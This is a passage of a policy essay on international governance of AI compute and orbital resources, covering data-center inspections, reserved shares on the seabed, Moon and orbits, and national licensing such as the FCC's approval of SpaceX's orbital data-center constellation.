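They also see limits to the comparison with AI. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks. Chemical inspectors can still largely follow procedures from 1997, but AI changes so fast that its inspectors would have to keep revising theirs. Staff would also be expensive, since a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000–3 million a year, compared with $80,000–130,000 for an IAEA or OPCW inspector.

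### Who sends the inspectors

The IAEA and the OPCW employ their own inspectors, but many agreements let the parties inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, some thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements, and in April 2026 several teams spent two days searching it for lessons about AI. The database contains 99 arrangements for checking compliance, from agreements concluded between 1959 and 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues report in *Who Watches?* that in agreements between two states, the parties did the checking themselves in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more members, the parties did the checking in only 53% of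 cases, a body created by the treaty did it in 26%, and an existing outside body did it in 21%.

International bodies account for about 21 of the 99 arrangements, but they carry out nine of the thirteen challenge verifications. Chennery and colleagues conclude that a credible institution matters most when one side suspects the other of cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a more practical reason for using international staff. Two states can manage visits to each other, but a hundred states would need thousands of separate arrangements. They also find that international inspectors use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

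These figures describe how governments designed their agreements, not whether those designs worked. The database gives an unused right to challenge the same weight as thirteen years of inspections at a factory gate. The teams also drew different conclusions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate. Chennery and colleagues would build toward one but begin with governments directly overseeing AI laboratories under bilateral agreements, which could probably start sooner.

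### An inspectorate for data centers

Inspectors of data centers would probably begin by counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes a method that needs no new technology. Each government declares its AI chips. Inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move them unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings because only a few factories make the chips, while a state might hide a building or spread a training run across many small ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register to track each chip from the factory to its user.

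A register shows where chips are but not what they do, so operators would also have to account for their chips' time. A center with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time, which is the hard part, about 4.4 million chip-hours remain unexplained. If a banned training run would have needed more than that, the center can show that it did not carry one out by itself.

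A later MIRI plan would also move all AI chips into monitored sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a version of this system in which inspectors have continuous access to the chips, while cameras and instruments record activity. Operators switch off any hardware that nobody can verify, and if the inspectors still have doubts, the power to the whole site can be cut from one place. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations and six challenge inspections, but only the MIRI plan concentrates the chips. Companies would presumably resist being told where to keep their chips.

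In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues, at Oxford and elsewhere, would rely more on equipment. They propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and adding a separate data center, checked by all sides, where computers could examine evidence without revealing the secrets in it. They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access, which they think can often substitute for technology that is not ready. A government that wants an agreement before the equipment is ready would therefore have to admit more inspectors.

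Andersson Sundén and colleagues have sketched an organization that might carry out these inspections. Its staff would continuously study electricity use, chip exports, cloud computing patterns and data that companies volunteer. They would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when something looked odd or a member asked. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation. This is a sensible response to the disuse of challenge inspections for chemical weapons, but it moves the argument to the earlier question of what counts as an anomaly. Members would have to agree on this, and each would know which thresholds its own data centers were likely to cross.

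### How many visits are enough?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, and in the Soviet case how many opportunities for spying, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and that year they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

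Science could not settle how many visits were enough. If the instruments had recorded 70 suspicious tremors a year, three visits would have covered about 4% of them and seven visits 10%. A senator who wanted certainty would have rejected both numbers, while one who thought that a small risk of being caught would deter the Soviet Union might have accepted either.

The arithmetic for data centers is similar. If inspectors visit 50 of 500 declared sites at random each year, a single violating site has a 10% chance of a visit. The chance rises if the violation continues for years, if inspectors travel more or if the chips are in fewer places:

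| Declared sites | Visits a year | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 41% |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 67% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 97% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

Concentrating the chips in 100 sites therefore raises a violator's chance of a visit more than doubling the number of visits would. Good leads help in the same way. If electricity records let inspectors narrow their search to 100 of the 500 sites, and the violator is among them, its chance of a visit also rises to 50%.

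However, a visit is useful only if the inspectors find something. Suppose a banned training run takes three months and leaves no trace afterward. If inspectors spread their 50 visits evenly over the year, their chance of catching the run in progress is only 2.5%. Reliable records would bring the chance of detection back toward 10%, because inspectors could then discover the run after it ended. But if the company has already trained and copied the model, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

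Whether 10% is enough depends on the penalty. Even if every visit exposed a violation, a government would gain on average by cheating unless the harm from exposure was more than nine times the benefit it hoped for. The embarrassment of exposure would deter some governments even at a lower risk, while others would accept a much higher risk if they thought winning the AI race would protect them from any penalty.

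Random selection would also distribute the burden unevenly. On average, a country with 300 of the 500 sites would receive 30 of the 50 visits each year, while a country with five sites would receive one every two years. The first would probably complain of harassment, and the second might want more visits to its rival. They would then be arguing over the number of inspections, as negotiators did in 1963, even if they agreed on every technical fact.

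### Sovereignty, espionage and hidden sites

The Soviet Union and the United States admitted each other's inspectors to facilities in Votkinsk and Utah because each got the same right in return. Their example counters the objection that no great power will, for reasons of sovereignty, let foreigners into its most valuable facilities. Consenting to a treaty is itself an exercise of sovereignty, and a government can still refuse a particular visit if it accepts the consequences. North Korea did so in 1993, when the IAEA asked to see two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. The refusal kept the inspectors out, but other governments learned from it that something was wrong. Inspection cannot force a powerful state to comply, so the other members need to decide beforehand how they will respond to a refusal.

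Espionage is the more serious problem. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, so other states can count them from orbit. Biotechnology is harder to monitor because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large AI data centers between the two. Their buildings and power supply are visible, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who checks one training run could learn how fast a country can mobilize its computers and how a company organizes its most valuable work.

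Managed access only partly solves this. At a chemical plant, the host can cover a machine unrelated to the accusation, but in a data center the suspicious activity may be the secret computation itself. Daley warns of a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubts, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Better AI can make this worse, since it may extract secrets from records that looked harmless when the host handed them over. He suggests designing the equipment to reveal only whether the host has complied, and letting the host check what the equipment has recorded. He admits that nobody has shown this would work across a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

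Separating sensitive work from other work would help, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. But a permanent exemption for military data centers would create an obvious place to hide a banned run. The United States and China would have to decide whether to accept such an exemption or allow some checks there too.

Hidden sites are the hardest case, because inspectors who choose at random from a list of declared sites will never visit an undeclared one. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where it had regularly checked declared material while the government ran a secret weapons program, partly at the same complex. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the agency obtained broader rights to visit undeclared places in countries that agree to them, but its inspectors still need a reason to pick a particular building.

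Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of an AI agreement that will fail first. The research group Epoch AI has located sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites and using public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller ones start to look like other buildings.

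The best answer is to control new chips as they leave the factory, since the industry depends on a handful of suppliers. If AI chips last about four years, as the European planners of a joint laboratory assume, a hidden stock that nobody can replenish will lose most of its value within a decade. But better training methods may meanwhile let a developer train a dangerous model with fewer chips. An agreement that starts while millions of chips are unaccounted for would be weakest in its first years and would get stronger only if the hidden chips wore out faster than training methods improved.

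## The case for reserving shares for latecomers

Inspection would let a poor country see what happens in other people's data centers, but it would not give it any computing time. Joint ownership might provide some, though mainly to states that can pay for a stake. A third group therefore wants to set aside part of each scarce resource for countries that cannot use it yet. This group includes many developing states and scholars of the common heritage of mankind, the doctrine that certain areas or resources belong to humanity and that everyone must share the benefits.

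The case for reserving shares for latecomers is mostly about timing. The countries that come first are usually the ones that were already rich, so a first-come, first-served rule favors them even though it sounds neutral. A country that launches its first large satellite system in 2045 will have the same legal right to use space as the United States, but that right will be worth little if the good orbits are full. The usual reply is that an unused share helps nobody, while early users pay for technology that later users get cheaply. That reply is stronger for computing, where an unused hour is lost, than for seabed ore, which will still be there in twenty years.

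### The orbit above the equator

In December 1976 Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Congo, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire, with Brazil as an observer, claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit directly above their territory. Under this Bogotá Declaration (published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, as *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries*, 1976), anyone keeping a satellite over one of these countries would need its permission and have to follow its law. Satellites already there would have no right to stay, although others could pass through. The parts of the orbit above the open sea would be common heritage, and international agencies would regulate them for everyone's benefit.

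The Outer Space Treaty bans national claims in space but does not define where space begins. The equatorial states argued that the geostationary orbit lies outside "outer space" because it exists only through the Earth's gravity, and that it is therefore a natural resource of the countries below. This argument is weak because the Earth's gravity also holds every other satellite, and the Moon. The claim would also have done little for most latecomers. Nepal and Bolivia are not on the equator, so they would have had to ask Colombia or Kenya for a place instead of competing with the United States for one. The states with space programs vigorously rejected the claims in the UN's space committee, according to *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study.

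The signatories' complaint was better founded than their claim to territory in orbit. They described what was happening as a "technological partition of the orbit", in which a few countries occupied the positions without ever claiming sovereignty. The signatories did not get the territory, but the International Telecommunication Union later set aside some frequencies and orbital positions for every country.

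### A promise about the Moon

Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Moon Agreement*) makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. No state, company or person can own the ground or the resources in it, even by building a station there.

The parties to the Moon Agreement left the sharing of benefits to an international regime, which they promised to set up once mining "is about to become feasible". They agreed that the regime should share the benefits equitably, and it must give special consideration to developing countries and to countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. The text gives no rule for weighing the two, so states with and without rockets could both cite it in their favor.

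Few states accepted even this, and no spacefaring power did. The agreement entered into force in 1984 and had eighteen parties by January 2018, according to Mayer's *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (2022). Saudi Arabia has since left. In *Exclusion or Sharing?* (2021), O'Brien proposes reviving the agreement by writing the missing rules on resources. He argues that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation already makes space a common-pool resource in law. Even if he is right, new rules under the Moon Agreement would bind only the states that joined it. They also would not cover data centers in Earth orbit, because the agreement applies to the Moon, orbits around it and other celestial bodies, but not to orbits around the Earth.

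### One site for the miner, one in reserve

The seabed is the only place where common heritage has a working institution. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Companies are mainly interested in nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The rules are in the Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), which combines the 1982 convention with changes made in 1994.

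A company first needs a member state to sponsor it. It then proposes an area large enough for two mines, divides it into two parts of equal estimated value and gives the Authority all its survey data on both. The Authority normally has 45 days to choose one part for the reserve, and the company gets a contract for the other. The procedure works like letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. The company has no reason to make one part worse, because it may end up with that part. It must hand over all the data because a company that hid its best samples could influence the Authority's choice.

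The Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, has the first option on the reserved part. If it declines, a developing state may apply, or a company that such a state sponsors and "effectively" controls. The convention also requires the Authority to share the financial benefits of all mining equitably, with particular attention to developing countries. To limit concentration, the Authority can refuse a new nodule contract if the sponsoring state already holds 2% of the seabed that is neither reserved nor closed to mining.

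Industrial countries objected to parts of this system, and the 1994 changes softened it. Originally, a miner had to license its technology to the Enterprise on request. Now the Enterprise and developing states have to buy technology on the open market or get it through joint ventures. The company that gave up a reserved site also got the right of first refusal on any joint venture there. If the Enterprise does not apply to use the site within fifteen years, that company may apply for it, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership.

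The fifteen years run from when the site is reserved or when the Enterprise starts to operate independently, whichever is later. The Enterprise has not started to operate independently, so no reserved site can have lapsed under this rule, however long it has been idle.

### What the Authority has delivered

By March 2026 the International Seabed Authority had 172 members and 31 exploration contracts, according to its annual report (2026). Nobody has applied to the Authority for permission to mine, and commercial mining has not begun anywhere, so it has no mining revenue to share. Its planned Common Heritage Fund is still a concept note. The Enterprise has an interim director-general, who has drafted model contracts and attended conferences.

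The clearest benefit so far is training. Contractors have to train people from developing countries, and in the year to March 2026 eleven of them offered 70 places, including master's fellowships and time at sea. But members still pay for the institution, which has a budget of $26.4 million for 2025–26. Contractors' fees make up about 18% of its revenue. A voluntary fund that helps experts from developing countries attend the Authority's technical and financial committees had no money left in March.

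The delay is partly due to the mining rules, which the Authority has been writing since 2014. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that members again failed to finish them in July 2026 and will resume in March 2027. One unsettled question is how to share the benefits. Some delegates doubt there will be much to share, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), and members must also consider compensating countries whose mines on land would lose business. Meanwhile, 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause because mining could damage the deep sea.

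Companies and governments signed 31 contracts knowing about the reserve and the duty to share, which is some evidence against the objection that sharing deters investment. Many have since slowed their exploration, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that they blame the lack of mining rules. A contractor can plan around a known royalty more easily than an unknown one. Still, exploration costs far less than a mine, and nobody will know whether the sharing rules deter miners until the members agree on a price.

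The reserve has also benefited companies from rich countries. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two contractors, NORI and TOML, which explore sites reserved for developing states. Both contractors are subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Whether this fits the reserve's purpose depends on what "effective control" means. Nauru may have effective control if the term means registering and regulating the contractor, but the parent company probably has it if the term means deciding how to spend the money. The treaties do not define the term, and the members are still negotiating a definition.

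### Mining with an American license

The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to speed up licensing. The Metals Company's American subsidiary then applied for many of the areas that NORI and TOML were exploring under their contracts with the Authority.

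The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the two contractors were breaking their obligations. The contractors asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend the inquiry. On July 18, 2026, the tribunal let it continue but told the Authority to respect the contractors' right to a fair procedure. The Authority's council extended NORI's contract by five years, because NORI had met the criteria for renewal, at the same July meeting where members discussed the threat from American licenses. NORI's parent company kept its claim under the international system while it pursued a second one under American law.

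In July the United States told the members that it had approved no applications. NOAA has since certified the subsidiary's exploration application, an intermediate step. Conservation groups sued over it on September 30, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company said on November 9 that it expected a decision on both its exploration license and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

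Other American decisions that month are easy to confuse with this one. The government's first exploration leases are in US federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction, as Tomassoni (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. A federal court then halted the administration's Pacific mining plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026). That ruling was based on American environmental law and does not settle who controls the international seabed.

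The potential effect on latecomers is large. In the main nodule field, between Mexico and Hawaii, companies have sought or received American rights to an area about half the size of the one the Authority has designated for mining. Some of these claims overlap with sites the Authority has reserved for developing countries. Both findings come from a Mongabay analysis, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, which The Maritime Executive published in October 2026.

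So the objection that non-members can ignore a sharing regime is largely correct. The 1994 concessions did not persuade the United States to join, and the Authority cannot stop an American ship. Its members have some leverage, because the convention forbids them to recognize rights to minerals that a company takes outside the system. The company may also need their ports, refineries or customers. In July, however, the members could not even agree to ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion on the legal consequences of such mining.

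### Computing time for countries without computers

The Seabed Authority demands half of each mining area, and where this rule works, it works because contractors need the Authority's permission. No authority for computing could demand half of each new data center, because a company needs permission only from the country where it builds. International programs to share compute have therefore relied on voluntary contributions.

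The UN has mostly worked on funding. In September 2024 its advisory body on AI proposed a global fund that would accept money and donated computing time. The same month the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement, which asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ideas on voluntary financing. In 2025 he recommended a Global Fund for AI, and in February 2026 he set a fundraising target of $3 billion, though no government is obliged to contribute.

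Even the full $3 billion would buy fairly little computing power. It would pay for fewer than 20,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, or under 200 each for a hundred countries, if each unit cost as much as in the proposed European laboratory, including buildings and staff. The fund would also have to pay for training, data and, later, replacement chips.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters probably in Shanghai. Chinese leaders presented it as a way to keep AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies, a concern many developing states share. But the proposal did not commit China to supply a stated number of chips or hours of computing time. A country that came to depend on Chinese machines might also have only replaced one dominant supplier with another.

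Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network at Davos in January 2024 with universities and other partners, including the research network Data Science Africa. It aims to give researchers in poorer countries access to existing supercomputers such as Alps in Lugano, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia processors. This can provide computing time without a new building or treaty. But access is a grant, so the owners decide who gets it and can end it.

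A reserved share would give countries a right to computing time, and it would not have to lie idle. Suppose a center with 10,000 chips sets aside 5% of its capacity, or 500 chips. If nobody has booked them by the evening before, the operator could sell the time to ordinary customers and pay the proceeds into a fund for latecomers. The seabed reserve cannot easily work this way, because the nodules are gone once a company has mined a site. The harder problem with compute is that many countries lack the engineers, data and reliable connections to use their hours, so the fund should probably pay for those first. The definition of effective control would matter here too, because foreign companies could otherwise claim the hours through local subsidiaries.

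### Before the orbits fill up

Orbital data centers revive the argument that the equatorial states started. Critics fear that large constellations, such as the one approved for SpaceX, will fill the best low orbits before poorer countries can launch their own. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* reports that the number of tracked objects in low orbit rose by 76% between 2019 and 2025. SpaceX's Starlink satellites made 145,000 maneuvers to avoid collisions in six months, or about 800 a day. A large operator can automate these maneuvers, but a university in a poor country may have a single small satellite with no engine and must rely on others to avoid it.

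Supporters of orbital computing could answer that poor countries will be able to rent time on satellites instead of building their own. The Space Review rejects this because commercial operators, under pressure from the American government, stopped selling satellite images of the region during the conflict between Iran and the United States. The example supports the point about dependence but is less relevant to crowding, since a country with a reserved orbit might still need a foreign rocket to put its satellite there.

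The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, much like the Bogotá signatories, describes the danger as appropriation without a claim of sovereignty. This slightly overstates the similarity to ownership, because satellites in low orbit keep moving, others can cross their paths, and an operator has to replace them every few years to keep its position. But a newcomer that faces higher collision risks and costs at every useful altitude may care little that nobody legally owns the orbit.

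The two critics want different remedies. The Space Review calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centers until there are international rules that include developing countries. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives would allow them but limit the total debris risk and the concentration of computing in orbit. The second remedy seems more practical, and the seabed's 2% rule is a precedent for limiting concentration. Such a limit would be harder to apply in orbit, because states would first have to agree on how many satellites each altitude can safely hold. They could then reserve part of that number for latecomers, perhaps letting early operators use the reserved share until their satellites need replacing.

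Any rule reserving shares for latecomers would need the support of the United States, which licenses the largest constellations and has shown in its approach to the seabed that it will act outside a regime it has not joined. Countries without rockets can still refuse radio licenses, and a group of them could demand cheap computing time or room in orbit in exchange for granting them. However, an orbital data center can also send its results to a ground station in another country, which can forward them by cable, so threatening to refuse a license would be less effective than it is with satellite broadband.

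## The case for national licensing

Anyone who wants to inspect a data center or reserve part of an orbit needs the consent of the government that licenses the owner. Defenders of national licensing would leave regulation entirely to that government. States would prevent conflicts between their companies through notices, shared tracking data and voluntary standards. Most infrastructure already works this way, although the ITU also has binding rules on which satellite system has priority for a frequency.

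The United States is the most powerful supporter of this view. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He said he trusted sovereign nations and the cooperation of their leaders instead. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only countries in the General Assembly to vote against the proposed members of a UN scientific panel on AI, even though the panel can only write reports. But the United States does not oppose every international check. In the same week as Kratsios's speech, Trump proposed using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons.

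Supporters also argue that one government can decide faster than many. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, replaced its rules for them. In a statement the FCC published with the decision, a commissioner called for "speed and simplicity" so that companies could operate hundreds of thousands of satellites. The new rules specify in advance when an application serves the public interest and reserve closer review for exceptional cases, according to Breaking Defense (2026). They also require operators to share tracking data.

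Speed matters to investors, who have to commit money years before a satellite earns any. It also seems reasonable for a state to decide what its companies may do in space, because it is already legally responsible for their activities there. A foreign government with a complaint then knows whom to approach.

Coordination between states can remain voluntary. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce began opening its space traffic system to foreign governments, starting with Britain and Australia, as reported in Ex Terra's *Orbital Data Centers, Golden Dome OTAs and a European Space Act Update*. The two governments have read-only accounts that let them see safety warnings but give them no say in what the United States licenses.

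### A million satellites on one application

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centers, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The company described the system, later named Starmind, as a first step toward a civilization that can use the Sun's full power, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The satellites would exchange data by laser with each other and with SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which would relay it to the ground. Radio would be a backup.

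In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX asked the FCC to waive three rules. One makes the FCC consider competing applications for the same frequencies together, so that the first applicant does not shut out the others. Another required operators to launch half their satellites within six years and the rest within nine. The third required most operators to post a bond, which they could lose if they missed the deadlines. These rules discourage companies from reserving frequencies they will not use. SpaceX argued that it could not shut out other operators, because it would use its radio links only occasionally and would claim no priority or protection from interference.

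The satellite operator Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, petitioned the FCC to reject SpaceX's plan. Amazon called the plan speculative and warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that a speculative plan could hardly harm competition, and that Amazon had launched only 180 of its 3,236 licensed satellites. The point about Amazon's launches is fair, but the argument about competition is weaker, because a rival may struggle to raise money for an altitude where SpaceX has permission to put a quarter of a million satellites, even if SpaceX never launches them.

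In its filing, SpaceX answered the complaint about crowding by calculating that tubes one kilometer wide around each of its planned orbits would fill 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The arithmetic is correct, but volume is a poor measure of crowding because orbits at the same altitude cross, and a new satellite has to avoid everything that passes through its altitude. Measured by altitude, the layout in the same filing takes up about 114 of the 1,500 kilometers, or 7.6%.

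That still leaves plenty of room, but not necessarily in the best orbits. About half of the satellites would use sun-synchronous orbits, some of which offer almost constant sunlight. Each ring in these orbits would hold more than 11,000 satellites about four kilometers apart, so one would pass a given point every half second. The Secure World Foundation, an American group that works on space sustainability, told the FCC that these orbits are in high demand and that approval without thorough analysis could restrict access for others. It also warned against "setting irreversible national authorization precedents without adequate safeguards".

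### What the FCC granted

The FCC's Space Bureau approved the application on November 25, 2026, in order DA 26-1273, and rejected all three petitions. The decision took just under ten months. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said it "opens a bold new frontier" for computing infrastructure. But EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) notes that the order grants only part of the application and defers the rest.

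The license covers six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, about a third of the range SpaceX had requested. The satellites may use radio only for tracking, commands and status checks, and only as a backup or in emergencies. SpaceX must accept interference from others and immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harm, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The license runs for fifteen years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

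SpaceX did not get the exemption from deadlines it wanted, but the deadlines are much looser than the old ones would have been:

| By November 25 | Satellites Starmind must have in operation | Under the rules in force when SpaceX applied |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 2033 | 1 | 500,000 |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

SpaceX can therefore meet every deadline before late 2035 with a single working satellite. If it then did only the minimum, it would have to add 500,000 satellites in the last two years, or about 680 a day. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work for Viasat, one of the losing petitioners, but the deadlines do suggest the FCC was not counting on rapid construction.

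SpaceX did not have to post a bond either, because the FCC's rules no longer require one from systems like this. The old bond rose to a maximum of $5 million, or $5 per satellite for a fleet this size, so it would hardly have deterred SpaceX from reserving more than it needed.

The largest gap in the approval concerns dead satellites. The FCC normally requires satellites to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. It deferred SpaceX's request for the option to leave some of the higher ones in disposal orbits around the Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that the FCC accepted the company's debris plan only for the two bands below 600 kilometers. Before using the other four bands, SpaceX must apply to modify its license and submit a final plan.

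In the layout that SpaceX filed in March, all 998,240 satellites would fly at 686 kilometers or higher, but the debris plan that the FCC has accepted does not allow any of them to launch. So although the United States has authorized a million satellites, SpaceX needs another decision before it can build anything like the system it described. The FCC will have more evidence for that decision if SpaceX starts in the lower bands, because the company must report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often they had to avoid a close approach.

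### Questions that no regulator examined

*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC found effects on the environment and astronomy to be outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX had argued for this result. American law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, but it exempts decisions whose effects fall entirely outside US jurisdiction. SpaceX pointed out that nobody may appropriate outer space, and concluded that satellites, including those on their way down, are outside the country.

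The argument is doubtful for satellites that burn up in the atmosphere or shine on American telescopes, because some of those effects reach the United States. The campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility was among those who asked for a review. Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026, *Comment*) wrote its submission, and one of them was formerly the top lawyer at the White House council on environmental quality.

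SpaceX also cited, as a fallback, earlier cases in which the FCC had concluded that burning satellites had no significant effect on the atmosphere. The FCC had relied partly on two European studies that found the effect negligible compared with other human activities, and an American appeals court had upheld the agency's decision. Those cases involved thousands of satellites, whereas a full Starmind fleet would send 200,000 a year into the atmosphere, or about 550 a day, if each satellite lasted five years. SpaceX sensibly promised to start small and compare the measured effects with its models before expanding, but it would be judging its own results.

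The Federal Aviation Administration reviews the environmental effects of rocket launches. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that the government has approved or cleared, but SpaceX says it would need thousands a year to reach its goal for orbital computing. So nobody has reviewed launches on the scale the full system would need.

The American Astronomical Society wants the FCC to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. SpaceX told the FCC that the agency had no power to regulate brightness. The company says it aims to make the satellites too faint for most people to see, and it is working with the National Science Foundation on the heat they give off, which can disturb infrared telescopes. European observatories and Britain's Royal Astronomical Society also sent comments, so foreigners could take part in the proceeding, but their governments had no vote.

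The FCC also declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense. That seems right, since investors bear the loss if the business fails, although other operators could be left with the debris. More surprisingly, SpaceX's 25-page reply to its critics covers interference, collisions, launches, brightness and environmental law, but not what the satellites may compute or for whom. The FCC became involved because the satellites would use radio, though only as a backup. If a company used no radio, the FCC's authority over its satellites would be in doubt.

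Defenders of national licensing could correctly reply that Congress can give these questions to another agency. A national system with a broader mandate would be better than the current one, but it would still have little reason to weigh effects on people abroad, who do not vote in American elections. A government could correct this by inviting affected states to comment and publicly explaining why it accepted or rejected their objections, while keeping the final decision.

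### Safety zones on the Moon

The main attempt to coordinate national decisions beyond Earth orbit is the Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in October 2020. More than 60 states have now signed, though not China or Russia. The Accords are a political commitment rather than a treaty. Signatories agree to be open about their plans, share scientific data and use common technical standards. With compatible landing structures, power systems and fuel stores, for example, one country's crew could use another's equipment.

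The most disputed part of the Accords deals with interference between neighbors. A rocket landing on the Moon blasts dust and gravel over long distances because no air slows them down, so the crew of a nearby station would want a warning. Under the Accords, a state tells the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General its safety zone, the area where its operation or an accident could reasonably cause harmful interference. Other signatories promise to notify that state and coordinate with it before they operate inside the zone.

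The state that sets up a safety zone under the Artemis Accords also decides its size. The Accords say the size should be reasonable, follow accepted scientific and engineering principles, and change with the operation. The zone ends when the operation ends, and any signatory may ask for the reasons behind its boundaries.

Critics say the safety zones in the Artemis Accords amount to appropriation, which the Outer Space Treaty bans. The first state to build on a sunlit ridge could declare a large zone around its station and keep everyone else out for decades. The Accords state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, so a company might mine inside a zone while its government asked others to coordinate before approaching.

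Supporters of safety zones reply that a zone gives the state that declares it no right to exclude anyone. The Artemis Accords require signatories to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and the Outer Space Treaty already requires states to consult about harmful interference. A safety zone makes that duty more precise by marking where it applies.

The supporters are right about the text, but in practice a visitor that learns its landing might kill someone will probably land elsewhere, whether or not it has a legal right to continue. The size of the zone therefore matters a great deal. A zone with a radius of one kilometer covers about 3 square kilometers, while one with a radius of five kilometers covers about 79 square kilometers and could take up ten kilometers of a narrow ridge. At sea, the safety zone around an oil platform can normally extend no more than 500 meters.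 The Accords set no such limit and provide no neutral body to settle disputes about what is reasonable.

Copying the maritime limit of 500 meters would be a mistake, because some lunar operations may need more. Signatories could instead agree on a standard distance for each type of activity and require a state to justify anything larger. They have promised to help develop wider international rules on zones. Those rules would be of little use without China's agreement, because China also plans a base near the south pole and is not bound by a zone created under the Accords.

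### A flag for data

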